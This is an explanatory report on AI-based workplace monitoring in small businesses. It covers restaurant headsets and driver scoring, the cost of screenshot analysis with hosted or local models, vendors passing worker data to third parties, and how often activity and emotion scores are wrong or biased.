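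The founders of Shire AI say they wanted to make the work fairer. According to the company's application for support, two of them worked in the same restaurant, where they walked around to check the tables and sent waiters out in simple rotation. Waiters often felt short-changed and yelled at them. American waiters live largely on tips, so a system that spreads guests evenly could well help them. But the software needs data on each waiter's workload to do this, and the owner can use the same data to rank waiters by speed.

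### Headsets and polite phrases

A headset makes speech easier to analyse than a shop microphone does, because it sits close to the worker's mouth and picks up less of the customer and the fryer. Speech recognition turns the recording into text and records when each phrase was said. A program then searches the text for set phrases and calculates the share of orders that include them. If it finds "thank you" in 150 of a worker's 200 orders, the rate is 75%. This doesn't require a language model, although one could recognise that "cheers, have a good one" also expresses thanks. Grading how warm the worker sounded is much more doubtful, and EU law bans most software that infers workers' emotions from their voices.

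Burger King is testing a headset assistant called Patty, which runs on OpenAI's technology and checks whether drive-through staff use polite phrases. The company says the tool is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" and that the key words are "one of many signals" to help managers understand service (Fortune, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, 2026).

In a small restaurant, though, only one worker may wear a headset on a given afternoon, so that afternoon's friendliness score would reflect that worker alone. Burger King's assurance therefore depends partly on how finely managers can break down the scores.

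Other systems have scored individuals openly for years. Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, describes one called Riley, which KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen outlets had begun to use. It collected sound and video and recorded how often employees offered a larger size or mentioned the loyalty programme. Riley's own case study on Dairy Queen mentioned "individual performance scores". GZERO Media's *Watching workers* reported that Riley was in 100 American stores and that it suggested feedback and bonuses.

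Friendliness is harder to define than an offer of a larger size. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, called scoring it "sort of pseudoscience", according to EPIC's *Fast Company*. She warned that such tools may penalise workers for an accent or a disability. Phrase counts have part of the same problem, because a speech recogniser that mishears a worker's "thank you" will record it as missing.

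### From a car journey to a driving score

Driver-scoring software gets a vehicle's position and speed from GPS, and usually uses a motion sensor as well. If the software counts any deceleration above 3 metres per second squared as hard braking, a driver who slows from 30 to 15 miles an hour in two seconds, a deceleration of about 3.4, will trigger it. It records the same event whether the driver was looking at a phone or a child had run into the road. To detect speeding, the software compares the vehicle's speed with the limit on a digital map, so it can record a violation by a driver who was within the limit if the map is out of date.

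The software then converts the events into points, and vendors do this very differently. Digital Matter, which sells vehicle tracking, starts each driver at 100 and deducts one point from the acceleration score for each harsh acceleration, so a driver with three scores 97. ServiceTitan, whose customers include plumbing and heating firms, weights each braking event by its severity, the hour and the weather. It sets the scale so that a driver with two hard-braking events gets a braking score of 70. If an employer required at least 85 for each behaviour, the driver with three events would pass and the driver with two would fail.

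ServiceTitan also adjusts for distance, by comparing each driver's miles with those of whoever drove furthest that day. Suppose a firm has two vans. A plumber drives 20 miles in one and has one braking event worth 10 penalty points, while a colleague drives 80 miles in the other. The plumber's relative distance is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, so the adjusted penalty is 10 ÷ 0.25, or 40 points. If the colleague is off sick, the plumber has driven furthest, and the penalty for the same braking event is 10 points.

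Pizza chains use a product called Drivosity, which scores drivers on speeding, hard braking, acceleration and cornering. The company behind it says it validates speed limits to keep the scores fair. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes Corrin Kearney, who delivers for a Domino's in North Texas. The store asked Kearney to install the app and keep it open throughout each shift. The app scored every trip out of 100 and displayed the results on a leaderboard for the whole crew.

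Kearney told Waite that drivers at the store have to stay above 85. Managers write up anyone below that, and the driver eventually loses access to the Domino's system and can no longer work. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," Kearney said. Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, presents the 85 threshold as a general practice at Domino's, but the detailed account comes from this one store. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's questions.

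In principle, whoever writes the warning can overrule the software. But Kearney, who is also a "driver captain", has to write up other drivers despite knowing that the app misses the circumstances. Drivers lose points for braking to avoid a crash or accelerating to join a motorway. They also find it hard to argue about a particular trip because, Wilkins reports, they say nobody has properly explained the scoring.

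Drivosity also has a feature called HustleTime, which measures how long the driver takes to walk from the store to the car, hand over the pizza and walk back. The company argues in *For Drivers* that aggressive driving saves only about 90 seconds, which is a good reason not to speed. But an owner who wants quicker deliveries without worse driving scores then has to save time elsewhere, such as on the walk to the door.

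According to the same page, drivers needn't use their own phones, because the GPS device is usually inside the illuminated sign on the car roof. Kearney's store used the phone app instead. This makes a considerable difference to workers, because they take their phones with them when they leave the car.

### What owners and makers say the tools are for

Makers of delivery tracking mostly talk about safety. Drivosity flags drivers who have stopped for a long time, and says its location sharing has helped save drivers who had fallen ill or been robbed. It also says scores can reduce accidents by up to 90%, a best-case figure from the seller. Some managers told the company that more than half of the complaints they received about reckless drivers were unfounded, so tracking records can also clear drivers who are wrongly accused. The drivers quoted on Drivosity's page are enthusiastic, though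 the company chose them. One from Papa John's says, with sound reasoning, that the scores take the pressure off because rushing now counts against her.

Owners want monitoring to do several things. In a testimonial published by Drivosity, operating partner Charles Peters says insurance costs fell by more than 30% in two years, and also praises the system for "providing data to increase productivity". Cameras also have several uses. Kirana AI, a start-up that sells to small grocers, offers to spot slipping hazards and raise an alert when someone enters a forbidden zone behind the till. Verkada's *Smart solutions for Restaurant security* advertises a way to trace a guest's or an employee's path across several cameras when an owner investigates an incident. In the National Restaurant Association's *Ring for restaurants*, which promotes Ring's cameras, a small restaurant owner says she used footage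 of a till mistake to train the employee who made it.

Monitoring could also help staff get their breaks. An attendance camera that logs when a barista leaves and returns would show if she had worked seven hours without a break, and a workload display could show a manager when it was quiet enough for her to take one. This helps her only if the owner checks for missed breaks as well as long ones.

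In their sales calculation for Brix Lens, the students expect a subscription of $150 a month per restaurant to save an hour of labour a day. At $15 an hour, the owner would save about $450 a month, three times the subscription price, by paying staff for about 30 fewer hours. The students acknowledge that kitchen workers may feel watched, and propose to make the data anonymous and describe it as help.

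### How franchising brings these tools into small firms

Many people who work at well-known chains are employed by a small business. In a franchise, a company licenses its brand name, recipes and systems to a local owner, who runs the restaurant and hires the staff. An owner with one pizza shop and 25 employees is a small business by the usual definition, but some franchisees own dozens of restaurants and are large employers.

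Franchising removes some of the obstacles that keep other small firms from adopting such software. The brand or its vendor has already chosen the product, trained the models and connected the till, so the owner needs little technical skill. Fortune reports that Burger King plans to make the app platform that includes Patty available to all its American restaurants by the end of 2026. Waite found promotional videos from Drivosity in which franchise owners and managers from Domino's and Papa John's praise the ability to track workers to the second.

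The owner gives up some choice in return. Narvaez and colleagues note that brands may restrict which vendors their franchisees use. The students plan to sell first to independent groups and young chains with 5 to 50 restaurants, which can sign up without a six-month approval process. They say the established makers of kitchen cameras sell mainly to the biggest chains. Shire also accepts restaurants with a single location, so independents can now get this kind of software without going through a brand.

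A franchise also separates the people who design the score from the person who acts on it. The vendor decides how many points a driver loses for a hard stop, the brand may set the standard, and the local owner signs the warning. A driver who thinks a score is wrong will naturally complain to the owner, who may know that the road was icy but can't change the formula and may never have seen it. The owner of Joanne's lettings agency, by contrast, could open the settings page and mark Facebook as productive.

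## What changes when the model is cheap or runs on the employer's own machine

The owner of Joanne's lettings agency can relabel a website on a settings page, but the vendor decides what the software records and how it calculates the score. With a general-purpose AI model, the owner can decide both. They give the model screenshots or camera frames and a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this person working on lettings?", and the model answers it for every picture. The model can run on a provider's servers or on a computer in the back office.

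For a firm with eight office staff, monitoring with a cheap model can cost less than a typical monitoring subscription, but the small saving matters less than the model's ability to read what is on the screen. If the model runs on the firm's own computer, no outside company receives the data or can refuse to serve the owner.

### Subscription, hosted model and local model

A monitoring subscription is a finished product, such as WorkTime or Hubstaff, that collects the records, labels them and displays the results. A hosted model is a general AI model, such as Google's Gemini, that runs on the provider's servers, and the customer pays by use. A local model runs on the employer's computer and is normally open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Hosted and local models only interpret records, so the firm also needs a program to take the screenshots and add up the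 model's answers.

| | Monitoring subscription | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Usually the vendor | The employer, though the provider receives every image | The employer alone |
| Who can refuse the customer | The vendor | The provider | Nobody, once the employer has the model |
| Skill needed | Filling in a settings page | Connecting a capture program to the model | The same, plus running the model on a suitable computer |
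| Record outside the firm | The vendor's logs and account data | Bills and temporary logs | None |

Some products don't fit neatly into one column. WorkTime, for example, also sells a version that customers can run on their own premises.

Vendors such as Teramind and Time Doctor restrict who can buy the hidden versions of their monitoring software. A model provider has less information about who is being monitored. Google logs prompts and responses for a limited period to enforce its policies, according to a summary of its terms by the developer of Dayflow, a screen-recording app. But a screenshot sent with a question may look much the same whether the sender is tracking herself or her receptionist. The developer of an open-weight model can set licence conditions but can't see what happens on the employer's computer.

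What a provider does with the screenshots can depend on whether the customer pays. Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini service to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. According to Dayflow's developer, the stricter paid-tier rules also cover free users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. So Google could use staff screenshots for product development if a shop in Ohio sent them through a free account, but not if a shop in Leeds did.

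### The cost for eight employees

Suppose eight employees each work an eight-hour day, and a program takes a screenshot of each one's screen every minute:

8 employees × 480 minutes × 21 days = 80,640 screenshots a month

That is ten times the rate in the Deskcove example. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. By default, the current Gemini models use 1,120 tokens for an image, according to Google's *Media resolution*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, costs $0.25 per million tokens of input and $1.50 per million tokens of output, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. If the owner's question and the model's answer each take 100 tokens, the monthly bill is:

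- images: 80,640 × 1,120 = 90.3 million tokens, or $22.58
- questions: 80,640 × 100 = 8.1 million tokens, or $2.02
- answers: 80,640 × 100 = 8.1 million tokens, or $12.10

The total is about $37. Google charges half as much for batches of requests that it can process later, which is fast enough for a daily report. WorkTime's cheapest plan costs $6.99 a month per employee, or about $56 for eight.

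| Arrangement | Monthly cost | Monthly cost in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low detail (280 tokens an image) | $20 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, default detail (1,120 tokens) | $37 | $18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, highest detail (2,240 tokens) | $59 | $30 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a newer and dearer model, default detail | $208 | $104 |
| WorkTime, Basic plan | $56 | – |

The settings affect the bill about as much as the choice of model does. A spreadsheet in small type may need the highest detail setting, which makes the hosted model cost slightly more than the subscription unless the owner uses batches. Google also charges for any reasoning the model does before it answers, and 500 tokens of reasoning per screenshot would add another $60. Sending the screenshots as video would cut the cost of the images from $22.58 to under $6, because Gemini uses 280 tokens a frame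 for video at the setting Google recommends for dense text.

Processing sound and camera footage is similarly cheap. An eight-hour headset recording takes 720,000 tokens, which cost 36 cents as input to Flash-Lite. The sandwich shop's 3,600 camera frames a day would cost about $1.15 if the model answered each one in ten tokens, or $30 a month if the shop opened 26 days. Shire's cheapest restaurant plan starts at $40.

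Running a local model mostly requires computing time. If the model takes two seconds per image, the month's screenshots take 161,280 seconds, or about 45 hours. That is just over two hours of processing for each working day, which an office computer could do overnight.

Two seconds an image is realistic for a very small model. *StepX-Edge* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.9-billion-parameter model that reads phone screens and runs on the phone's own chip. The model starts answering after 0.84 seconds and then produces 98 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.9 seconds. It uses at most 1.4 GB of memory. An office monitor shows more text than a phone, and a larger model would be slower. But even at ten seconds an image, a day's screenshots would take less than 11 hours to process.

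If the computer draws 300 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 45 hours cost about $2.70. If the firm has to buy a $1,500 computer for the job and keeps it for three years, that adds about $42 a month. A local model is cheapest only if the firm already owns a suitable machine. A firm that has to buy one needs another reason to run the model locally, such as keeping the data in the building.

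### Why reading the screen matters more than the price

At default detail, the hosted model saves $19 a month compared with the subscription. If the eight employees earn $15 an hour, that is about 0.1% of their $20,160 monthly wages. If the owner spends 40 hours building the system and values that time at $15 an hour, the work costs $600, which the savings take more than 31 months to cover. An owner who only wants to know how long each program was open has little reason to leave the subscription.

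WorkTime's AI rates only programs and websites, whereas a vision-language model can read the page. If it read the adverts for flats and the tenants' references, it could count Joanne's 40 minutes on Facebook and 60 minutes on the reference-checking site as work. Her score would then rise from 62.5% to 83.3% (400 ÷ 480), although the model would still miss her phone calls. The employer could also have relabelled Facebook, but a label covers the whole site, while a model can distinguish an advert for a flat from a friend's holiday photos.

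The same screenshots may contain a message from Joanne's doctor or a tenant's bank details. The owner can also change the question at any time, from "Is she working?" to "Is she looking for another job?", and apply it to last month's screenshots as well as today's. A conventional product offers only the categories its vendor built in.

Employers could always read their staff's work, but before AI a person had to do the reading. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college. She discovered that an administrator was reading her students' essays, some about abuse and eating disorders, and her comments on them. A colleague criticised her casual tone, and a few months later the college didn't renew her contract, though she doesn't know the exact reason. The college was not a small firm,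 and the report doesn't mention AI. With a model, an employer could check the tone of every teacher's comments without having someone read them all.

A person who glanced at each of the 80,640 screenshots for two seconds would take 45 hours, the same as the local model, and would cost $672 at $15 an hour. Few small firms would pay that, so the low price of using a model matters, but further price changes matter much less. If Flash-Lite cost three times as much, the bill would be $110, or $14 per employee, which is still less than an hour's wage.

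### Tools people use on themselves

All the parts of such a system already exist, mostly in tools for people who want to track their own time. Dayflow records its user's Mac and uses a hosted or local model to write a timeline of the day. Its developer says it can distinguish "researching on YouTube" from "watching cat videos", which software that only logs which programs are in use can't do.

Dayflow originally captured one frame a second and analysed the recording every 15 minutes, according to a technical review by the software company VirtusLab. By default, it deleted the raw recordings after three days. The current version takes periodic screenshots and deletes old files when they reach a storage limit. Users can set the limit between 1 and 20 GB or turn it off. The app is free, and a $20 monthly plan includes hosted analysis. For users who connect their own Gemini account, the default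 model is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the one used in the calculation above, according to the release notes in Dayflow's *Compare Versions*.

Dayflow makes many more model calls when it uses a local model. Gemini can process a whole stretch of video, so Dayflow calls it twice per batch, once to transcribe the recording and once to write the timeline. A local model describes 30 separate frames and then merges the descriptions, which takes at least 33 calls. With a batch every 15 minutes, an eight-hour day takes 64 calls to Gemini or more than 1,000 to the local model. Dayflow's developer warns that local models can be worse at complex summaries and drain the battery faster.

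Dayflow lets the person being recorded control the record. She can pause the recording, correct the text or delete everything. Dayflow's *Product details* (2026) calls the AI's descriptions drafts and tells users to check them before sharing them or billing from them. It also says the app doesn't automatically send anything to a team. The app has no payroll approvals. If an employer ran a similar program on staff, the employer would decide whether workers could pause the recording or check, correct and delete what it produced.

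An owner may not need a programmer to set up a monitoring tool. *ActivityWatch + local LLM*, a forum post, describes how a South Korean user who knows no programming language built a tool with AI help in about a week. The tool uses Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to turn logs from the time tracker ActivityWatch into a story of the day. The model reads only the logs, not the screen. The user ran a 31-billion-parameter version through a hosted service, but in this one person's impression, a 12-billion-parameter version on their own computer gives very similar results in a similar time.

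The user wrote the rules to suit their own habits. ActivityWatch records only the window in use, but they often have a YouTube video playing beside the browser, so the tool adds the video to the record and separates focused time from "media multitasking". The user can ignore that figure if the video was only music, but an employee whose boss had written the same rule would have to explain the figure.

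Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, also builds compact vision-language models, described in its *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026). They have 2 and 8 billion parameters and are intended for drones, robots, cars and surveillance cameras. The company gives three reasons for running them on site: sending video takes a lot of bandwidth, private images are safer when they stay there, and the network may fail.

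Preferred Networks also asked the model to identify what workers were doing in images from a real factory, choosing from ten kinds of task. Posture and surroundings reveal little about the task, so the researchers described the tools used for each one, including their shape and colour. Without training on the factory's images, the model chose correctly 53.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A record that was wrong about nearly half the images would still be a poor basis for judging anyone.

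None of these developers built their tools for small employers to monitor staff. Dayflow and the ActivityWatch script are for people who track themselves, and PLaMo 2.1-VL is for industry. News coverage doesn't seem to document any case of a small employer using a local model to monitor its workers. Such cases may exist without being reported, because the owner would have no vendor to advertise them and no outside company to reveal them.

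### Where subscribers' data goes

With a subscription, the data leaves the firm, and some of it goes beyond the vendor. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, published in May 2026 by Levi Kaplan, Stephanie Nguyen and four co-authors, tested nine products: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. Nguyen, a senior fellow at Columbia Law School, led the study. The vendors' listed customers range from Uber and Tesla to Pro 1 Painters, a house-painting business in Alabama.

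The researchers signed up to each platform as a boss, created a worker's account and logged in as the worker. Northeastern Global News' *Workers’ information shared with third-party companies, new research reveals* (2026) explains that they used HTTP Toolkit, a program that intercepts internet traffic, to see what the websites and apps sent and to whom. This let them observe the data being sent instead of relying on privacy policies. They tested trial accounts, not a working firm's accounts. The data went through ordinary web trackers, so the finding would be the same if none of the products used AI.

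All nine platforms passed on identifying data, such as the worker's name, email address and company. The researchers counted 121 instances in one session, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. They found 104 instances in web browsers and 39 in mobile apps, with some overlap. Managers' accounts were involved in 76 of the 121 instances and workers' accounts in 45, so an owner who uses one of these platforms may be sharing their own name and email address too.

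The platforms also sent technical data, such as IP addresses, device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each platform sent data to between 14 and 54 of them. Only Hubstaff and Time Doctor published the names of the companies that receive data, but *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* reports that both lists were incomplete. Three platforms could track a worker's precise location while the app was in the background, and three could require access to the phone's motion sensors before a worker could clock in.

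Northeastern University somewhat overstated the numbers when it announced that the platforms were sharing data with "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies". A count of domains can exceed the number of companies, because one company can own several, as Google owns both google.com and googletagmanager.com. Some recipients also provide ordinary business services, such as Stripe, which processes payments, and Intercom, which provides customer support.

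Two vendors gave substantive replies. Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, told The Verge that the researchers had apparently confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure employee application (Feiner, 2026, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*). Nguyen replied that the researchers had followed the whole route a worker takes from deputy.com through the login, and that names, email addresses and company names went to third parties whenever anyone used the application. Hale also told the researchers that Deputy shares the minimum necessary and that most of that data can't identify anyone, which doesn't rule out the names and email addresses they found.

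Time Doctor first sent the researchers a reply from a chatbot. A spokesperson later told Feiner that the company doesn't share activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertising platforms or data brokers, but does use standard marketing tools, including Meta's. That statement may well be consistent with the study, which doesn't report that screenshots or productivity scores went to advertisers. The "pages visited" could be pages on the platform's own site, which ordinary trackers record. Hubstaff promised the researchers a reply, and When I Work asked them to send their findings again.

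Names and email addresses are enough to connect a worker with other records about her. Data brokers sell services that match an email address to a home address and phone number. In *Worker's Data Should Not be a Business Asset*, a follow-up, Nguyen writes that the trackers probably don't distinguish workers from consumers, so an advertising company could add someone's employer to a profile it already has. The researchers fear this could create a hidden market in workers' reputations, but they haven't shown that one exists. Northeastern's Alan Mislove says he hopes for more research on what the recipients do with the data.

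### What a local model leaves to the owner

A local model can stop this flow as long as the capture program, the model and the results all stay on the firm's computer. Facebook and Google then receive nothing from them. According to Dayflow, an outside AI assistant receives any data it retrieves from the app, even when the app stores everything on the user's Mac. If an owner analyses the screenshots in the office but then asks a hosted chatbot to write the warning letter, the owner still sends Joanne's record to a provider.

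An owner who builds the system also does without a vendor, whose terms may restrict hidden monitoring and whose support staff can explain why a score suddenly fell. The owner may have nobody else to ask. The person who wrote the question for the model also reads the answers and decides about the worker, and might not notice that the question was bad.

A vendor's copy of the record can also help a worker. If Joanne disputes a warning, the vendor may still have logs from that day, and the owner can't easily alter them. With a local system, the only copy is on the owner's computer, where the owner can edit it, delete it or lose it in a disk failure. Dayflow's original default deleted screenshots after three days, which would protect Joanne's privacy. But if she received a warning two weeks later, only the model's description would remain, and she would have no screenshots to show if it was wrong.

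Security becomes the owner's job as well. VirtusLab estimated that 72 hours of Dayflow recordings take up about 5 GB, so eight employees would produce about 40 GB. These files could show customers' bank details, private messages and anything else that appeared on a screen. VirtusLab points out that anyone with access to the computer's files could copy the raw recordings before the app deletes them. A subscription vendor can also be breached, but it normally has staff to handle encryption and updates, while a firm of eight may have one office computer and a password everybody knows.

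European and British data protection law still applies to an employer who keeps the data in the building. The American researchers' proposals, however, mainly concern outside vendors, and Nguyen acknowledges that they may not fully cover data an employer collects itself. A ban on selling or sharing workers' data wouldn't affect an owner who shares it with nobody, but limits on what an owner may collect and how long they may keep it would apply to a local system if lawmakers extended them to employers.

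## How often the scores are wrong

A score can be wrong or misread in three ways. The model may mislabel an activity, for instance by taking a spreadsheet for a shopping site. It may correctly record that an employee wasn't typing but miss that she was working, because she was on the phone to a tenant. Or the owner may read too much into an accurate figure, since a month of data on four employees is too little for a fair comparison. A better model would mainly fix the first problem.

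### Why most idle flags can be wrong

Suppose a program labels each minute of Ben's time in the sandwich shop as working or idle, and is right 90% of the time about both. Ben is really idle 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 minutes:

- 50 are idle, and the program correctly flags 45 of them
- 950 are working minutes, and the program wrongly flags 95 of them

The program flags 140 minutes, but only 45 of those flags (32%) are correct. Ben works so much more than he idles that wrongly flagging 10% of his working minutes produces more flags than his idle minutes do.

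The same program's flags are more often correct for a worker who is idle more. If Carla were idle 20% of the time, the program would flag 260 of her minutes, and she would have been idle in 180 of them, or 69%. An owner who confronts staff over single flags will therefore be wrong most often about the person who works hardest.

Ben's total is also wrong. The dashboard shows him as idle 14% of the time, nearly three times the true figure of 5%. If the errors were independent, chance would typically move the dashboard figure by about 1.6 points in a 480-minute day, but by only a third of a point over 21 days. Averaging over a month would therefore make the figure steadier but leave it close to 14%. In practice, errors come in runs, because a bread rack that blocks the camera's view of Ben is probably still blocking it a minute later, so even the monthly figure would vary more than this.

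Some errors repeat every day, so averaging doesn't remove them. If Joanne's software counts her 80 minutes of daily calls as idle, after 21 days it has wrongly recorded 28 idle hours, and her idle share is still 17%. The owner may well trust the monthly average more than one bad day, although both are wrong by the same amount.

### How well models recognise what workers are doing

Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose or experimental models on pictures, not the products that small firms subscribe to. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?* (January 2026), Bui, Chodosh and Tavakoli tested three models on 1,000 photos of building sites. They asked each model whether each of ten actions, such as carrying materials or taking a break, and each of ten emotions appeared in the photo. They compared the answers with a human annotator's labels. The F1 score in the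 table combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of real cases the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Actions: right answers | Actions: F1 | Emotions: right answers | Emotions: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 0.756 | 77.3% | 0.712 |
| Florence 2 | 56.8% | 0.497 | 58.2% | 0.414 |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 50.0% | 0.466 | 51.0% | 0.461 |

LLaVa-1.5 did about as well as a coin flip. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time about whether somebody was taking a break, close to the 90% in Ben's example, but only 63% of the time about hand tools. The models tended to confuse teamwork with talking to a supervisor, and "focused" with "determined", which people might also struggle to tell apart in a still photo.

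All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what an owner could use now. *AVA-VLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, could spot workers without required safety gear, such as hard hats. The researchers also trained a version, also called AVA-VLM, that looks at a shrunken picture first and zooms in on anything unclear.

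| Who judged the photos | Share of flags that were right | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no extra training | No flags | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained on construction photos | 94.4% | 16.8% |
| AVA-VLM, shrunken picture first | 68.5% | 45.2% |
| AVA-VLM, full-size picture first | 73.4% | 64.7% |
| Humans | 95.6% | 66.6% |

Without extra training, the model never flagged a violation. It still classified nearly 90% of the photos correctly, because nearly 90% showed no violation. A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how common violations are.

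The models found far fewer violations at long range or in less detailed pictures. The conventionally trained model found 20% of violations at short range and 8.7% at long range. When the researchers cut the width and height of AVA-VLM's first picture to a quarter, the share it found fell from 64.7% to 28.4%. An owner who chooses the lowest image detail to save a few dollars a month may lose accuracy in the same way.

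*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers solar installation and vehicle repair, two trades with many small firms. In it, 26 models judged whether computer-generated pictures would be acceptable proof of the work. The best models scored an F1 of 0.61, against 0.59 for a single human rater. In the scenes where the researchers could trace the errors, most wrong rejections came from misreading the picture. The models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning, for example. An installer who had measured correctly could therefore have the photo rejected, and a firm that counted rejections would hold it against them.

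The best models were good at reading text in the pictures. Screenshots are mostly text, so a model probably interprets Joanne's screen more reliably than footage of Ben's counter.

### Correct labels that miss the work

Software can read Joanne's screen correctly and still misjudge whether she is working. Hubstaff acknowledges that if software can't tell a pause for thought from an inactive screen, it will log a programmer working through a hard problem as inactive. Flowace's *Idle Time Tracking Rules That Don’t Backfire* reports that idle time may be only 10–20% in client support but 40–70% in sales or management, where it often includes phone calls and thinking. By those figures, a firm that warned everyone above 30% would warn typical salespeople but not typical support staff, however hard either group worked.

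The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, interviewed 11 trade, advocacy and research organisations for *Digital Surveillance* (2025). All 11 said employers could misinterpret productivity data, for instance because they didn't understand everything a worker's job involved. One researcher said that workers read, think and mentor away from the screen. Another described a hotel housekeeper who can't finish a room because there are no towels. The software correctly records the room as unfinished, and the housekeeper is reprimanded. In a small hotel, the person who reviews the data may also be responsible for the missing towels.

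Cameras in delivery vans can cause the same problem. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on workplace software, describes a company that had put AI cameras in its vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost a bonus as a result. The cameras may well have measured the distance between the vehicles correctly, but the system wrongly attributed it to the driver.

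### Too few people to compare

Even a correct and relevant measure can mislead in a small team. Suppose two waiters each serve 100 tables a week, and each table has a 5% chance of complaining, whoever serves it. Each waiter can expect five complaints a week, but in about one week in seven, chance alone will put them at least five complaints apart, for example at eight and three. An owner who sees this will probably think one waiter is much worse. Few owners wait ten weeks before judging, although a gap of 80 to 30 over that period would be very hard to put down to luck.

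More weeks of data don't help if the two waiters do different work. If one always works Saturday nights and the other always works Tuesday lunches, the owner can't tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the waiters or the shifts. A large chain could compare hundreds of waiters who all work Saturday nights.

The owner could use a benchmark from other firms, but GAO reports that researchers are concerned such benchmarks may be based on too few women, older people or people with disabilities. The workers measured may also do a different job from the owner's staff. A national average for "administrative staff" would be a poor standard for Joanne, who also takes emergency calls about burst pipes.

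### Reading emotions

Emotion recognition is software that claims to infer feelings from a face, voice or body. Models have recently become quite good at one part of this, describing an expression as another person would. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, all small enough to run on a well-equipped office computer, on 2,500 computer-generated faces. Four psychology experts had rated each face for 40 emotions. On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, including anger and amusement, the agreement score between two experts was 0.468, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score between a model and an expert averaged 0.553, so the models matched an expert better than a second expert did.

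Across all 40 emotions, agreement among the experts was only 0.202. If psychologists can hardly agree on whether a face shows interest or contentment, there may be no correct answer for the software to find. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, a 2026 paper, warns that systems hide this disagreement by giving a single label, such as "sad".

The wording of the question can also change the scores considerably. Hallmen and colleagues reanalysed an earlier test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance. The prompt had required it to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, so it had to invent most of them. With a prompt that dropped this demand and added examples, it scored 0.432 on the same faces. An owner who asks a model for "three signs that Ben was unmotivated today" will likewise tend to get three, even if there were none.

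All of these ratings describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. Hallmen and colleagues cite research disputing that expressions reliably match emotions. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a study of people working with robots, a model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to observers' labels, but only 0.693 to the emotions participants reported. The two figures come from separate experiments, and participants may have misremembered their feelings, so the gap is only suggestive.

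Software is especially likely to misread a worker who is concentrating. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared software's readings of users' emotions with the users' own reports. In five of the eight cases where users said they were attentive, the software detected disgust. It also read most calm users as angry, disgusted or sad. The numbers are very small, but software could make the same mistake with a bookkeeper who frowns while checking figures.

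Some evidence, however, suggests that software can detect feelings to a degree. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, a program called FaceReader estimated whether people felt positive or negative. Its estimates correlated with their own reports at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another. There was no significant correlation for arousal, or how worked up people felt. Neither group was being monitored at work, where people have good reason to hide their feelings.

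Emotions are harder for AI to recognise in video than in still pictures. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* that general models did worse than specialist video software and tended to label rare emotions as common ones. Changing the order of the frames made little difference, which suggests that the models treated a video as a set of unordered photos. Brief expressions last a quarter to half a second, so a shop that analyses one frame every ten seconds will miss nearly all of them.

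A researcher told GAO that call-centre software that scores workers' voices can penalise them for not sounding cheerful when cheerfulness would be inappropriate. A dental receptionist, for example, could lose points for sounding serious when a patient rings in pain.

### Whose scores are worse

If the software makes more mistakes about some people than others, averaging won't make the comparison fair. Suppose two drive-through workers both thank every customer, but the speech recogniser catches 95% of one worker's thanks and only 80% of the other's because of the second worker's accent. Their scores are 95% and 80% every month. If workers who score below 90% get a warning, the second worker gets one because of the software's mistakes.

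Four of the organisations GAO interviewed raised this concern about accents. Seven said monitoring could disadvantage workers of certain races and ethnicities, and GAO found two studies in which tools could misjudge Black workers' performance. In 2024, GAO also reported concern about productivity monitoring that ignores a disabled worker's need for more time. Most of this evidence is informed opinion rather than measurements of how often the tools are wrong.

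Newer measurements don't show a simple pattern by skin colour. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five emotion recognition models on photos of children. The models scored almost the same for Black and White children, at 0.60 and 0.61, but lower for South Asian children. If dark skin were the cause, the scores should have been lowest for Black children. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that the models were trained on too few South Asian faces. The result may not hold for adults.

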